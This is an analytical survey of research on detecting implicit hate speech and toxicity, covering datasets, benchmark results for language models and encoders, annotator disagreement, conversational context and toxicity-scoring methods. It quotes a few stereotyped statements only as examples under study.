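For Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets that prominent hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets containing words typical of each group's ideology, then used a classifier and two word lists to remove openly offensive ones. Three crowd workers labeled each tweet in a sample of the remainder. By majority vote, they labeled 4,909 tweets implicit hate, 933 explicit hate and about 13,300 not hateful.

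The six classes were too subtle for the crowd workers, so three trained research assistants assigned them. The assistants also rejected about 15% of the tweets that the crowd had called implicit hate. Some classes were very small (there were only 57 veiled threats), so the researchers added examples from their own collection and two other datasets. The final set has 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, each labeled with the group it targets and a plain statement of what it implies.

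*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3. Of these, 98.2% have no slur or swear word. For each group, about half the statements are toxic and half are harmless. Human reviewers judged 94.5% of the toxic statements in a sample to be hate speech, and about 90% of the statements in a sample of 792 could pass as human writing. *ToxiGen* shows that language models can produce implicit toxicity that widely used classifiers miss.

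Latent Hatred contains real tweets, but they come from a narrow range of American extremists and are about events from 2015 to 2017. ToxiGen is much larger and more balanced, but all its text comes from GPT-3, a 2020 model whose style may be easy for detectors to learn. Detectors tested on TRuST were much more accurate on GPT-3's statements than on text by people, so a high score on ToxiGen may overstate how well a detector handles implicit toxicity elsewhere.

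### What recent models score on Latent Hatred

*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested general-purpose and specially trained models on two tasks from Latent Hatred. In one, the models labeled tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. In the other, they sorted implicitly hateful tweets into the six classes. The paper also tested the models on HateXplain, whose posts contain more explicit abuse. The table gives macro F1, which is averaged over all the labels.

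| Model | Training on the dataset | Latent Hatred, three labels | Latent Hatred, six classes | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-chat | none | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-32B | none | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ModernBERT | all the training data | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all the training data | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
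| Llama 3.1 8B | part of the data, with written explanations | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Implicitness only partly explains these low scores, since the untrained models do about as badly on HateXplain. The scores are also low because these models haven't learned how each dataset separates its labels, such as "offensive" and "hateful" in HateXplain.

Training on all the data raised Llama to 0.72 on HateXplain but only to 0.62 on Latent Hatred's three labels, hardly better than GPT-4.1 without training. Part of the low score probably comes from using macro F1, which gives explicit hate a third of the weight even though it makes up about 5% of the labeled tweets. ElSherief and colleagues had also already removed tweets containing words on their lists of slurs and swear words, so the remaining explicit hate lacks the usual vocabulary and is easy to confuse with implicit hate.

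Adding 16 examples to the prompt raised GPT-5-chat's score from 0.51 to 0.60 on the three labels but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.40 on the six classes. All four general-purpose models scored lower on the six classes with examples than without, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 0.15.

None of these models dates from 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current models. Newer models also don't consistently score higher than older ones. GPT-5-chat, the newest in the table, is the best untrained model on the six classes but scores below GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini on the three labels.

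### Whether larger models close the gap

Delaval and colleagues compared many models on 1,388 French forum comments, half of them toxic. Their benchmark covers toxicity in general, but much of the toxicity is implicit, and their definition includes anything that could make people feel unwelcome or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini classified 87% of the comments correctly, and the larger GPT-4o classified 84% correctly. The table shows that models with similar accuracy can make different errors.

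| Detector | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 30.4% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 31.7% | 83.6% |
| Mistral Large | 96.3% | 24.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama Guard | 37.9% | 2.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65.6% | 11.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on written reasoning | 84.9% | 12.0% | 86.5% |

On this benchmark, the large general-purpose models missed almost none of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones. Llama Guard missed most of the toxic comments, so the claim that subtle harm is missed holds here for Llama Guard but not for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's false alarms would cause trouble on the original forum, where fewer than 5% of comments are toxic, because even at 5%, about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

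Delaval and colleagues' labeling method may have hidden some misses. GPT-4o-mini first analyzed every comment, and the researchers accepted its "harmless" labels without human review. In a check of 500 comments, people agreed with essentially all of these labels. But a coded remark that GPT-4o-mini interpreted literally could have entered the benchmark as harmless, and a detector that flagged it would be marked wrong. This may also have raised GPT-4o-mini's own score, although Delaval and colleagues argue that it didn't, because the models differed only on comments that a person had labeled.

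In Spanish, training mattered far more than size. Mármol-Romero, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Nuanced Toxicity Detection in Spanish*, collected 4,011 comments from readers of 16 news outlets. About 42% are "slightly toxic", a label for sarcasm, mockery and similar remarks without offensive language. In a test of whether comments were toxic, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Training | Macro F1 |
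|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | trained on the comments | 0.785 |
| RoBERTa-base-bne | 125 million | trained on the comments | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | five examples in the prompt | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | five examples in the prompt | 0.475 |

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 0.206, but after training it was only 0.017 ahead of an encoder with one sixty-fourth as many parameters. Size made more difference between the two untrained models. It is unclear from these results whether training teaches a model to interpret irony better or only where the annotators drew the line between criticism and slight toxicity.

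### Whether written reasoning helps

A model that writes out what a remark implies before judging it might make inferences that it would otherwise skip. Delaval and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on step-by-step analyses by GPT-4o-mini, which restate the comment, describe its tone, name any implicit technique and rate its toxicity. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 86.5%, but the steps of training contributed very different amounts:

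| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| Written analyses | 62.1% |
| + repeating the rare toxic comments | 82.3% |
| + giving the final verdict more weight than the reasoning | 85.7% |
| + training on pairs of better and worse answers | 86.5% |

Training on the analyses alone made the model worse. Only 4% of the training comments were toxic, and the model learned to label nearly everything harmless. Repeating the toxic comments fixed this and produced by far the largest gain. No version of Qwen3-4B was trained on labels without the analyses, so the contribution of reasoning is unknown. CamemBERT, a small French encoder that writes no reasoning, reached 81% after training on the same comments.

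A model may identify the right clues in its written analysis but not use them in its verdict. The trained model rated the tone of a comment that called three French celebrities "the famous Arabs" as 80% sarcastic and 70% pejorative. It then gave the comment a low toxicity score on the grounds that the tone was neutral.

Nghiem and colleagues also trained models to explain their labels. Each model wrote explanations for both the correct label and the wrong ones, then learned to prefer the explanation for the correct label. On Latent Hatred's three labels, a Llama trained this way on 7% of the data scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the Llama trained on all the data without explanations. On the six classes, it scored 0.60 against 0.67, even with 57% of the data.

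The gain on three labels may not come from the explanations alone. The amounts of data suggest that these models trained on 256 tweets per label, with as many examples of explicit hate as of implicit hate. That balance would help with the rare explicit label, which counts for a third of the score. The models had also already trained on a separate collection of toxic posts with explanations.

A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a label is right. GPT-4o-mini judged at least 96% of the explanations consistent with their labels. That share is much higher than the models' accuracy, so some of those explanations must have accompanied wrong labels. The training method also depends on models being able to explain wrong labels.

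Wei and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can contain useful information about implicit hate that doesn't appear in its written answers. They asked models from 2023 whether each tweet in Latent Hatred was implicit hate or neutral, then trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the same models' hidden states.

| Model | F1 when asked | F1 from hidden states | Best F1 from hidden states with coding types |
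|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Baichuan 2, 13B | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

About 35% of these tweets are implicit hate, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 0.52. All three models scored lower than that when asked directly. The classifier did better, but it was trained on thousands of labeled tweets, so some of its advantage probably comes from learning how the annotators used the labels.

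The last column shows scores when the input also included names, explanations or examples of the six coding types. It overstates their benefit because it shows the best of 21 variants for each model. For the 7B Llama, the score of 0.70 comes from one of seven variants that average 0.65. Adding more information often lowered the score, and Wei and colleagues found that it made models more likely to flag neutral statements about sensitive groups.

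### A benchmark for marking implicit hate

Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025), in *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, argue that a label for a whole sentence doesn't show which words convey the hateful implication. Their benchmark, from the 2025 Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), aims to cover both classifying sentences and marking spans. But all its scores on Latent Hatred and on SBIC, a collection of biased social media posts, are for spans, so it can't show whether sentence labels or span labels detect implicit hate better.

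The spans also mark the target of the hate rather than the harm. In the paper's example, a complaint that immigrants are taking all the jobs, the marked words are "Immigrants" and "jobs". Neither word demeans anyone, because the harm lies in the claim that connects them. The instructions state that the text is hate speech, so a model can mark the right group without detecting any hate. Neither dataset had suitable labels, so an OpenAI GPT model supplied them, and a high score therefore measures agreement with GPT rather than with people.

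The table gives F1 for these spans. The last column combines Latent Hatred, SBIC and OffensiveLang, a set of 8,270 statements by ChatGPT.

| Model | Parameters | Latent Hatred | SBIC | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.0 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| HateBERT | 110 million | 68.5 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| ModernBERT | 125 million | 72.2 | 75.1 | 68.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.1 |
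| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 72.5 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 71.1 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 70.8 | 74.2 | 71.5 |

Boudraa and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee better results, because RoBERTa-Large beat Llama 3.2 with about a third of the parameters, and ModernBERT did nearly as well as RoBERTa-Large on the separate datasets. But the comparison is confounded because the encoders (the two BERTs, ModernBERT and RoBERTa) were trained on labeled spans, while the other models only received instructions. The two SmolLM2 models are more comparable, and the larger one scores about two points higher on each separate dataset but slightly lower on the combined one. All the models are tiny by current standards, so the benchmark can't show how a large model would perform.

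Instruction-tuned models scored 1.3 to 2.3 points higher than their base versions. In that comparison, Llama 3.2 scored 68.5 on Latent Hatred with instruction tuning and 66.8 without it, but the table above lists 70.8. This unexplained difference is at least as large as the effect of instruction tuning.

**Few-shot training.** With ten training examples, the tuned version of the smaller SmolLM2 scored 64.0 on Latent Hatred and 68.2 on SBIC. With the full training data, it scored 66.0 and 69.8. The scores varied little across ten random choices of examples, which suggests that a few examples are nearly enough. But elsewhere the paper gives 66.0 and 69.8 as the same model's scores with no training. If both descriptions are right, the full training data added nothing and the ten examples slightly lowered the model's scores.

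On OffensiveLang, ModernBERT has an F1 of 0.89, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.78. Flagging every statement would give the same F1, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.80, because 80% of the statements are offensive.

Models often flagged "Non-binary is a concept for progressive people", which Boudraa and colleagues consider a mildly opinionated remark, but often missed "Women are too emotional for politics", a plain stereotype. Many span errors were boundary mistakes, such as marking only part of a phrase. A topic analysis of missed SBIC posts found clusters about gender, political ideology and identity. There was no similar analysis of the posts that models detected, so these clusters don't show that models miss those topics more often than others.

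### Why detectors learn the wrong clues

Many datasets of hate speech come from searches for offensive words. In two widely used ones, 70% and 74% of the hateful posts contain a swear word, compared with 3.2% in Latent Hatred. A detector trained on the older datasets can get most labels right by recognizing swear words, so it may not learn to detect anything subtler. A test set from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem.

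Group names are another misleading clue. ToxiGen cites a finding that over 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people in SBIC are toxic. A detector trained on these posts can do well by treating the name itself as a sign of toxicity, but it may then flag harmless statements that mention a minority and miss toxic ones that don't name the group. One of the missed examples in ToxiGen says that a group is good at sports and entertainment but little else, and refers to the group only as "they".

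ToxiGen has about as many harmless as toxic statements for each group, so a group's name doesn't predict whether a statement is toxic. Training existing classifiers further on ToxiGen improved their performance by 7% to 19% on three datasets of human-written implicit toxicity. This fits the explanation that the classifiers had learned the wrong clues, although the number of new implicit examples could also have helped.

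General-purpose models also react to group names. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed only the group in implicitly hateful sentences. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored sentences from Latent Hatred between 0 and 1, the variance across groups averaged 0.11 to 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.34. On ToxiGen, the variance was 0.03 to 0.05. Models newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo may be more consistent.

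Some variation between groups is justified, because the same wording can be more toxic about one group than another. What a sentence implies often depends on what people already believe about the group. For example, saying that a group is "naturally good at math" repeats a stereotype about some groups but is just odd praise for others.

Ren and colleagues nearly eliminated the variance by telling the models to give almost equal scores and to vary them in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01. That pattern alone has a variance of about 0.00007, which is close to most of their results. The experiment therefore shows that the models followed the instructions, but it didn't measure whether their scores became more accurate.

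### When people disagree about the label

Some apparent misses may be mistakes in the labels or reasonable differences of opinion. All three crowd workers gave the same label to only 45.6% of the tweets in Latent Hatred. The trained assistants agreed moderately on the six classes, with kappas of 0.55 to 0.61. This disagreement limits how well any detector can score, as it does with span labels.

One error that Wei and colleagues list involves a tweet in which a user asks why people don't look at four countries where Black people never faced redlining, a form of housing discrimination. The tweet is labeled "not hateful", but the model classified it as implicit hate. The model may have been right, because the question can imply that discrimination doesn't explain Black people's disadvantages, which would make it a pseudo-rational argument.

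Clearer rules can improve agreement among annotators. Mármol-Romero and colleagues began with four levels of toxicity and a kappa below 0.30, and ended with three levels and a kappa of 0.74. They refined their guidelines over four rounds, but they also merged "toxic" with "very toxic", the pair that caused most of the confusion, and merging labels raises agreement without making irony easier to recognize.

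Two datasets can also contradict each other even when each is labeled consistently. RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity dataset, labels as toxic a comment that mentions an article on why girls are bad at math. Delaval and colleagues call it non-toxic because it attacks nobody directly. But their benchmark gives models a definition that counts demeaning stereotypes as toxic, even ambiguous ones. A model that follows that definition could lose points for flagging such a comment.

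### Failures of unit and failures of inference

A failure of unit occurs when a detector flags a harmful sentence on its own but misses it in a longer text, for example because averaging the sentence scores dilutes the high one. A failure of inference occurs when the detector misses the sentence even on its own. Scoring smaller units can fix dilution but not a failure of inference.

Dilution can hardly explain the misses in these datasets, because the texts are short. ToxiGen's statements average 90 characters, Latent Hatred consists of tweets, and the ToxiFrench comments have between 5 and 25 words, so a whole-text detector is already judging about one sentence. Scoring each word of "Women are too emotional for politics" separately would only make detection worse, since none of the six words is offensive. Raters likewise found no word to mark in some toxic comments.

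| Problem | Example | Would scoring smaller units help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | One sneering sentence in a long, helpful answer | Yes, if the detector flags the sentence on its own |
| Missing inference | "Women are too emotional for politics" | No |
| Missing knowledge | "Swedes" as a code for another group | Only if the detector knows the code |
| Missing context | "I just worry that Northtown children would struggle at our school." | No, but the rest of the conversation might |
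| Disputed label | The article on why girls are bad at math | No |

A token-level detector that uses the whole prefix can still catch an implicitly toxic sentence, but it is hard to train the detector to mark the harmful word when no word is the obvious choice. Labels that mark the point where a text becomes harmful, like those for HaloGuard 2.0, avoid this problem.

Detecting implicit toxicity can also require outside knowledge. GPT-4o-mini identified a distorted name in one French comment as Adolf Hitler's, because the misspelling sounds like the name. It interpreted the comment about "Swedes" as a remark about prices. Unlike the pun, the word "Swedes" contains no clue that it stands for another group, so a detector has to learn the code from somewhere else.

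## Tests that vary the surrounding conversation or the length of the text

A detector can miss a toxic remark because it has too little context to interpret the remark, or because too much harmless text surrounds it. Researchers test for the first problem by having people and detectors judge the same comment with and without the surrounding conversation. They test for the second by placing harmful sentences among harmless ones. In both tests, the text being judged should stay the same while the text around it changes, so that any change in the verdict can be attributed to the surrounding text.

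### How often context changes people's judgments

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowd workers label the toxicity of 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

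Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, found almost the same rate in 10,000 random news comments, where 5.3% of the labels changed. When raters had the previous comment, the share who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the Wikipedia study, but in that study, context raised perceived toxicity more often than it lowered it.

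Two other studies found much larger effects. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), crowd workers judged 8,018 tweets with the earlier tweets in the thread and, about three months later, without them. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. Many tweets contained swearing that seemed aggressive on its own but friendly in the conversation. The correlation between swear words and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

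In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had raters label 6,846 Reddit comments as hateful, neutral or counter-hate (opposing the hate in another comment). Showing raters the previous comment changed 38.3% of the labels. For example, "Found the short guy!" seems neutral on its own, but it mocks short men when it answers a man who has just told tall passengers to pay for better seats. Many of these changes involve the counter-hate label, which raters can hardly assign without seeing the comment being opposed. If neutral and counter-hate count as one class, the published percentages imply that about 21% of the labels changed.

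### Why the studies disagree

The rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the comments. Only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments looked toxic without context, so at most 11 could prove harmless, while 239 could prove toxic. Among the tweets, 1,472 looked abusive, so many more could prove harmless. For the Reddit data, Yu and colleagues searched for hate words and kept the comments that contained them, along with the replies. Both are unusually sensitive to context, because a hate word may be part of a rebuttal and a harmless-looking reply may endorse the hate.

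A fairer comparison treats the raters without context as a detector and the labels given with context as correct. The published counts then give these results:

| Comments | How researchers chose them | Labels changed | Precision without context | Recall without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 from Wikipedia | at random | 5% | 64% | 44% |
| 8,018 tweets | from threads with an earlier tweet | 13% | 41% | 75% |
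| 6,846 from Reddit, hateful or not | by hate words in the comment or the one before | 21% | 64% | 57% |

Context matters for few comments overall but for a large share of the toxic ones. Nine of the 16 Wikipedia comments that were toxic in context looked harmless alone. That sample is tiny, but about a quarter of the abusive tweets and 43% of the hateful Reddit comments also looked harmless alone.

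Some labels would have changed even without new context, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. A control group judging the comments twice under the same conditions would show how many. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one of the three researchers instead reviewed the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and concluded that context was responsible in 55% of cases. In 31%, one of the two labels was a mistake regardless of context, and the remaining 14% were too unclear to settle. By this count, context changed the label of about 7% of the tweets, much closer to the 5% in the random samples. The random samples presumably contain rating mistakes too, so their true rates may be lower than 5%.

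### What detectors gain from the conversation

Detectors have gained less from context than these results suggest. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested several on Wikipedia comments that people had labeled in context, and found that giving the detectors the previous comment did not consistently improve their performance. Perspective API's AUC rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the difference was smaller than the standard error of either figure. The researchers explain that context-sensitive comments are rare. Their test was also too small to detect a modest gain, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labeled in context were toxic, which leaves about 30 in each test set.

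Menini and colleagues report that a BERT detector's macro F1 was 0.89 for single tweets and 0.77 when it also had the previous tweet. The labels changed along with the input, so the drop doesn't show that context makes detectors worse. The labels given in context are harder to predict because swear words are a weaker clue to them.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, keeping the labels the same and changing only the input. Their context detectors encode each earlier message separately and combine the results with the comment. The table gives F1 for toxic messages, using the best of three such detectors on each dataset. Choosing the best one slightly favors context.

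| Messages | Message alone | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Menini and colleagues' tweets, with some labels corrected | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Only the tweets whose labels had changed | 0.194 | 0.220 |
| Reddit comments, found by hate words | 0.803 | 0.811 |
| Gab comments, found by hate words | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Crowd workers' attempts to fool a detector | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 0.748 | 0.765 |
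| Comments from Reddit forums with much abuse | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| Only the abusive ones for which raters needed context | 0.562 | 0.681 |

The paper's text gives gains of 0.14 and 0.17 for the two sets of tweets, but its results table gives 0.01 and 0.03. The table's only large gain is in the last row, which covers about a third of the abusive comments in the dataset. Because all the comments in that row are abusive, precision is always 1, and the F1 scores imply that recall rose from 39% to 52%. A detector could achieve that just by flagging more comments, but this one also did slightly better on the full dataset, where false alarms lower the score.

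The context detector learned to recognize the harm in remarks such as "shouldnt have dropped out of school then", a reply to someone who had complained about a 12-hour workday. A detector given only the remark classified it as harmless.

Test results also depend on how researchers supply the context. Xenos and colleagues joined the previous comment to the one being judged and sent both to Perspective API as one text. This reduced its errors only on comments for which context had changed the share of raters saying "toxic" by at least 20 percentage points. But the score then covers both comments, so an insult in the first can raise the score of a polite reply. *ModelCitizens* (2025) used the same method for Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, but gave large language models the context, the statement and the reply under separate labels, so only the language models' input identified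 the text to judge.

Joined texts can also exceed a detector's length limit. In experiments by Anuchitanukul and colleagues, simple joining lowered F1 from 0.803 to 0.669 on Reddit comments collected using hate words. They attribute the drop to the input being cut off.

Short, relevant context seems to work better. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 0.12 on average. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier studies with mixed results. In some, context raised F1 by two to six points, while in others generic context had no effect or made detection worse. As of November 2026, most detectors still processed comments in isolation,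 according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

Berezin and colleagues propose measuring a comment's toxicity by the share of its replies that have negative sentiment, so the measure adapts to each community's norms. However, a guard that has to judge an answer before anyone reads it can't use this measure, and a polite but unpopular opinion could score high.

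### Using a slur and mentioning one

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Northtowners are lazy" uses an insult, while "It's unfair to call Northtowners lazy" mentions the insult to reject it. The second sentence is an example of counterspeech, which opposes harmful speech and often has to repeat some of it. A word list containing "lazy" would flag both sentences.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on hateful statements and on replies that experts wrote to counter them.

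| Detector | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 with instructions about mention | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The instructions in the last row explained the difference between use and mention, gave examples and asked the model to reason before answering. They removed most of the false alarms and only slightly increased the misses. GPT-4 could therefore make the distinction but often didn't without these instructions. These models are old by 2026 standards, and the margins of error are wide (±7.5 percentage points for Perspective API and ±5 for GPT-4 without instructions).

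The error rate also varied with the targeted group. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of counterspeech about Jewish people but only 0.8% of counterspeech about migrants. Quotation marks did not reduce errors. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 flagged two of the seven with quotation marks and six of the 83 without. Seven replies are too few for a conclusion, but replies to misinformation followed the same pattern, at 25% with quotation marks and 10% without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that this is because people quote word for word when the language is especially severe.

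The detectors in this test were given only the reply, without the statement it answered. People make similar mistakes without context. 18.7% of the Reddit comments that raters recognized as counter-hate in context had looked hateful to raters who couldn't see the previous comment. One example is "You're a sick person," a reply to an obscene remark. A detector needs the earlier comment to judge that reply correctly. Instructions to distinguish mentioning hateful language from using it wouldn't help, because the reply quotes nothing.

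Scoring smaller units of text can make this problem worse. If a reply quotes an insult and then rejects it, as in "They are thieves. That is false," a detector that scores each sentence separately can't take the rejection into account when it scores the insult.

### When an answer is toxic only because of the prompt

Whether a chatbot's answer is toxic can also depend on earlier text. The simplest case is an answer that only expresses agreement. The table shows how two possible answers would be classified after each of two questions.

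| Question | Answer "Yes" | Answer "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Are people from Northtown honest? | harmless | demeaning |
| Are people from Northtown thieves? | demeaning | harmless |

A guard that scores only the answer must give "Yes" the same score after both questions, so it gets exactly two of the four cases right, no better than guessing. A guard that scores only the question does equally badly. The guard has to interpret the question and answer together, because scoring them separately and adding the scores fails for the same reason that fixed word scores failed on the sentences about honest people and thieves.

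Giving a guard the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will judge the response itself. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had both the prompt and the response but judged largely by the prompt. Comparing a guard that is given the prompt with one that isn't can therefore reveal two faults. The guard without the prompt misses responses that agree with a harmful prompt, while the other may wrongly flag a good answer to a bad question.

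Anuchitanukul and colleagues tested detectors on chatbot conversations, and their results give a rough idea of how much the earlier text matters. Crowd workers had tried to provoke the chatbots into writing offensive messages. A detector trained on single messages had an F1 of 0.748, and adding up to 31 earlier messages raised this to 0.765. Training on these conversations mattered far more than context, since Perspective API, which was not trained on them, scored only 0.516 on the same messages. Most of the offensive messages were apparently recognizable without context, although a word list scored only 0.121.

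This result is weak evidence about bare agreement in today's chatbots. The dataset includes users' messages as well as chatbots' answers, and the label "unsafe" covers profanity and personal attacks, which usually need no context. The gain of 0.017 could hide a large improvement on a small number of agreements. A more direct test would change only the prompt, so that a harmless "Yes" became a harmful one. It would also need different answers to the same prompt, to check that the guard's output didn't depend on the prompt alone.

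### Harmful sentences in long inputs

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested whether language models overlook harmful sentences in long texts. They mixed harmful and harmless posts at random, numbered them and asked a model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The posts came from a set of offensive tweets, a set of toxic Wikipedia comments and the Latent Hatred dataset. In the main tests, they used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, varied the harmful share from 5% to 50% of the text, and repeated each setting 128 times.

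The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They behaved similarly:

| What changed | Effect on the harmful posts |
|---|---|
| More harmless posts, same number of harmful ones | recall and precision fell |
| Larger share of harmful posts | recall and precision rose |
| Longer input | recall fell |
| Harmful posts in the first, middle or last third | recall was generally highest in the first third and lowest in the last |
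| Explicit or implicit harm | explicit harm was easier to find |

The paper also reports that performance peaked when about a quarter of the text was harmful, but this is true only for macro F1, which also counts harmless posts. When half the text was harmful, the models found harmful posts more reliably but wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

Precision falls when harmful posts are rarer, even if the detector judges each post equally well, and this explains part of the changes in precision. Recall is more informative because it would stay the same if list length had no effect.

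The fall in recall resembles dilution, but averaging sentence scores can't have caused it, because the models judged each post separately. Averaging also wouldn't explain why they found harmful posts less often near the end, since an average doesn't depend on where the harmful sentence is. The models may have given less weight to some parts of a long input. Mistral was an exception on two datasets, where it did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser attribute this to the way it processes text in overlapping windows.

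The models may also have raised their threshold for flagging a post. When Llama judged the Latent Hatred posts one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. In long lists, the models flagged a share much closer to the true one but often chose the wrong posts. If a model flags fewer posts when harmful ones are rarer, its recall can fall even if it ranks the posts just as well. Comparing the models' scores for every post could separate these explanations, but lists of flagged post numbers can't.

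Judging posts one at a time wasn't clearly better than judging them in lists. Llama caught more harmful posts when it judged them one at a time, but it also raised more false alarms. When harmful posts made up 5% to 10% of the text, its macro F1 was slightly higher with lists on two of the datasets. The two methods also used different instructions and examples, which could explain part of the difference.

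Much of the difficulty of detecting implicit harm was already present when the researchers tested posts alone. The next table gives recall for single posts, from tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts.

| Posts | Llama 3, explicit / implicit | Qwen2.5, explicit / implicit | Mistral, explicit / implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 96% / 88% | 89% / 69% | 98% / 89% |
| Offensive tweets | 94% / 81% | 87% / 59% | 90% / 72% |
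| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 99% / 97% | 98% / 88% | 99% / 95% |

Qwen2.5 missed 41% of the implicitly offensive tweets even when it judged each one alone, so splitting a long text into sentences can't recover those. The experiment doesn't show whether length makes implicit harm harder to find by more than it does explicit harm, because it compared explicit and implicit posts in lists at only one length, 1,500 tokens.

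Random lists let the researchers control length, share and position independently, but they are unlike real documents. The neighboring posts provide no useful context and may mislead a model that connects them. A long chatbot answer has one topic and one author, so a sudden insult might be easier to find, but a demeaning claim that builds up over several paragraphs might be harder. The three models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less recall as inputs grow.

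## Audits of the toxicity scores used to evaluate language models

Researchers also run toxicity detectors on thousands of a language model's answers to measure how often it writes toxic text. Perspective API has been the standard detector since 2020. The result is usually one or two numbers per model. Several audits have checked how much these numbers depend on the length of the answers, the version of the detector and the groups of people the text mentions.

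### How RealToxicityPrompts measures a model

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, introduced the usual procedure. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. A language model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective API gives each continuation one score. Researchers then report two numbers, separately for toxic and harmless prompts:

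- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and five continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | At least one of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.80 | yes |
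| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40 | no |
| C | 0.60, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.70, and the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 67%. Only 6 of the 15 continuations (40%) score 0.5 or more. Prompt A has one toxic continuation and prompt C has five, but both raise the toxicity probability by the same amount.

Both measures depend on a model's worst attempt, so they are much higher than the chance that a single answer is toxic. In the original study, GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on harmless ones. If a share p of continuations is toxic and every prompt carries the same risk, the toxicity probability is

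1 − (1 − p)²⁵

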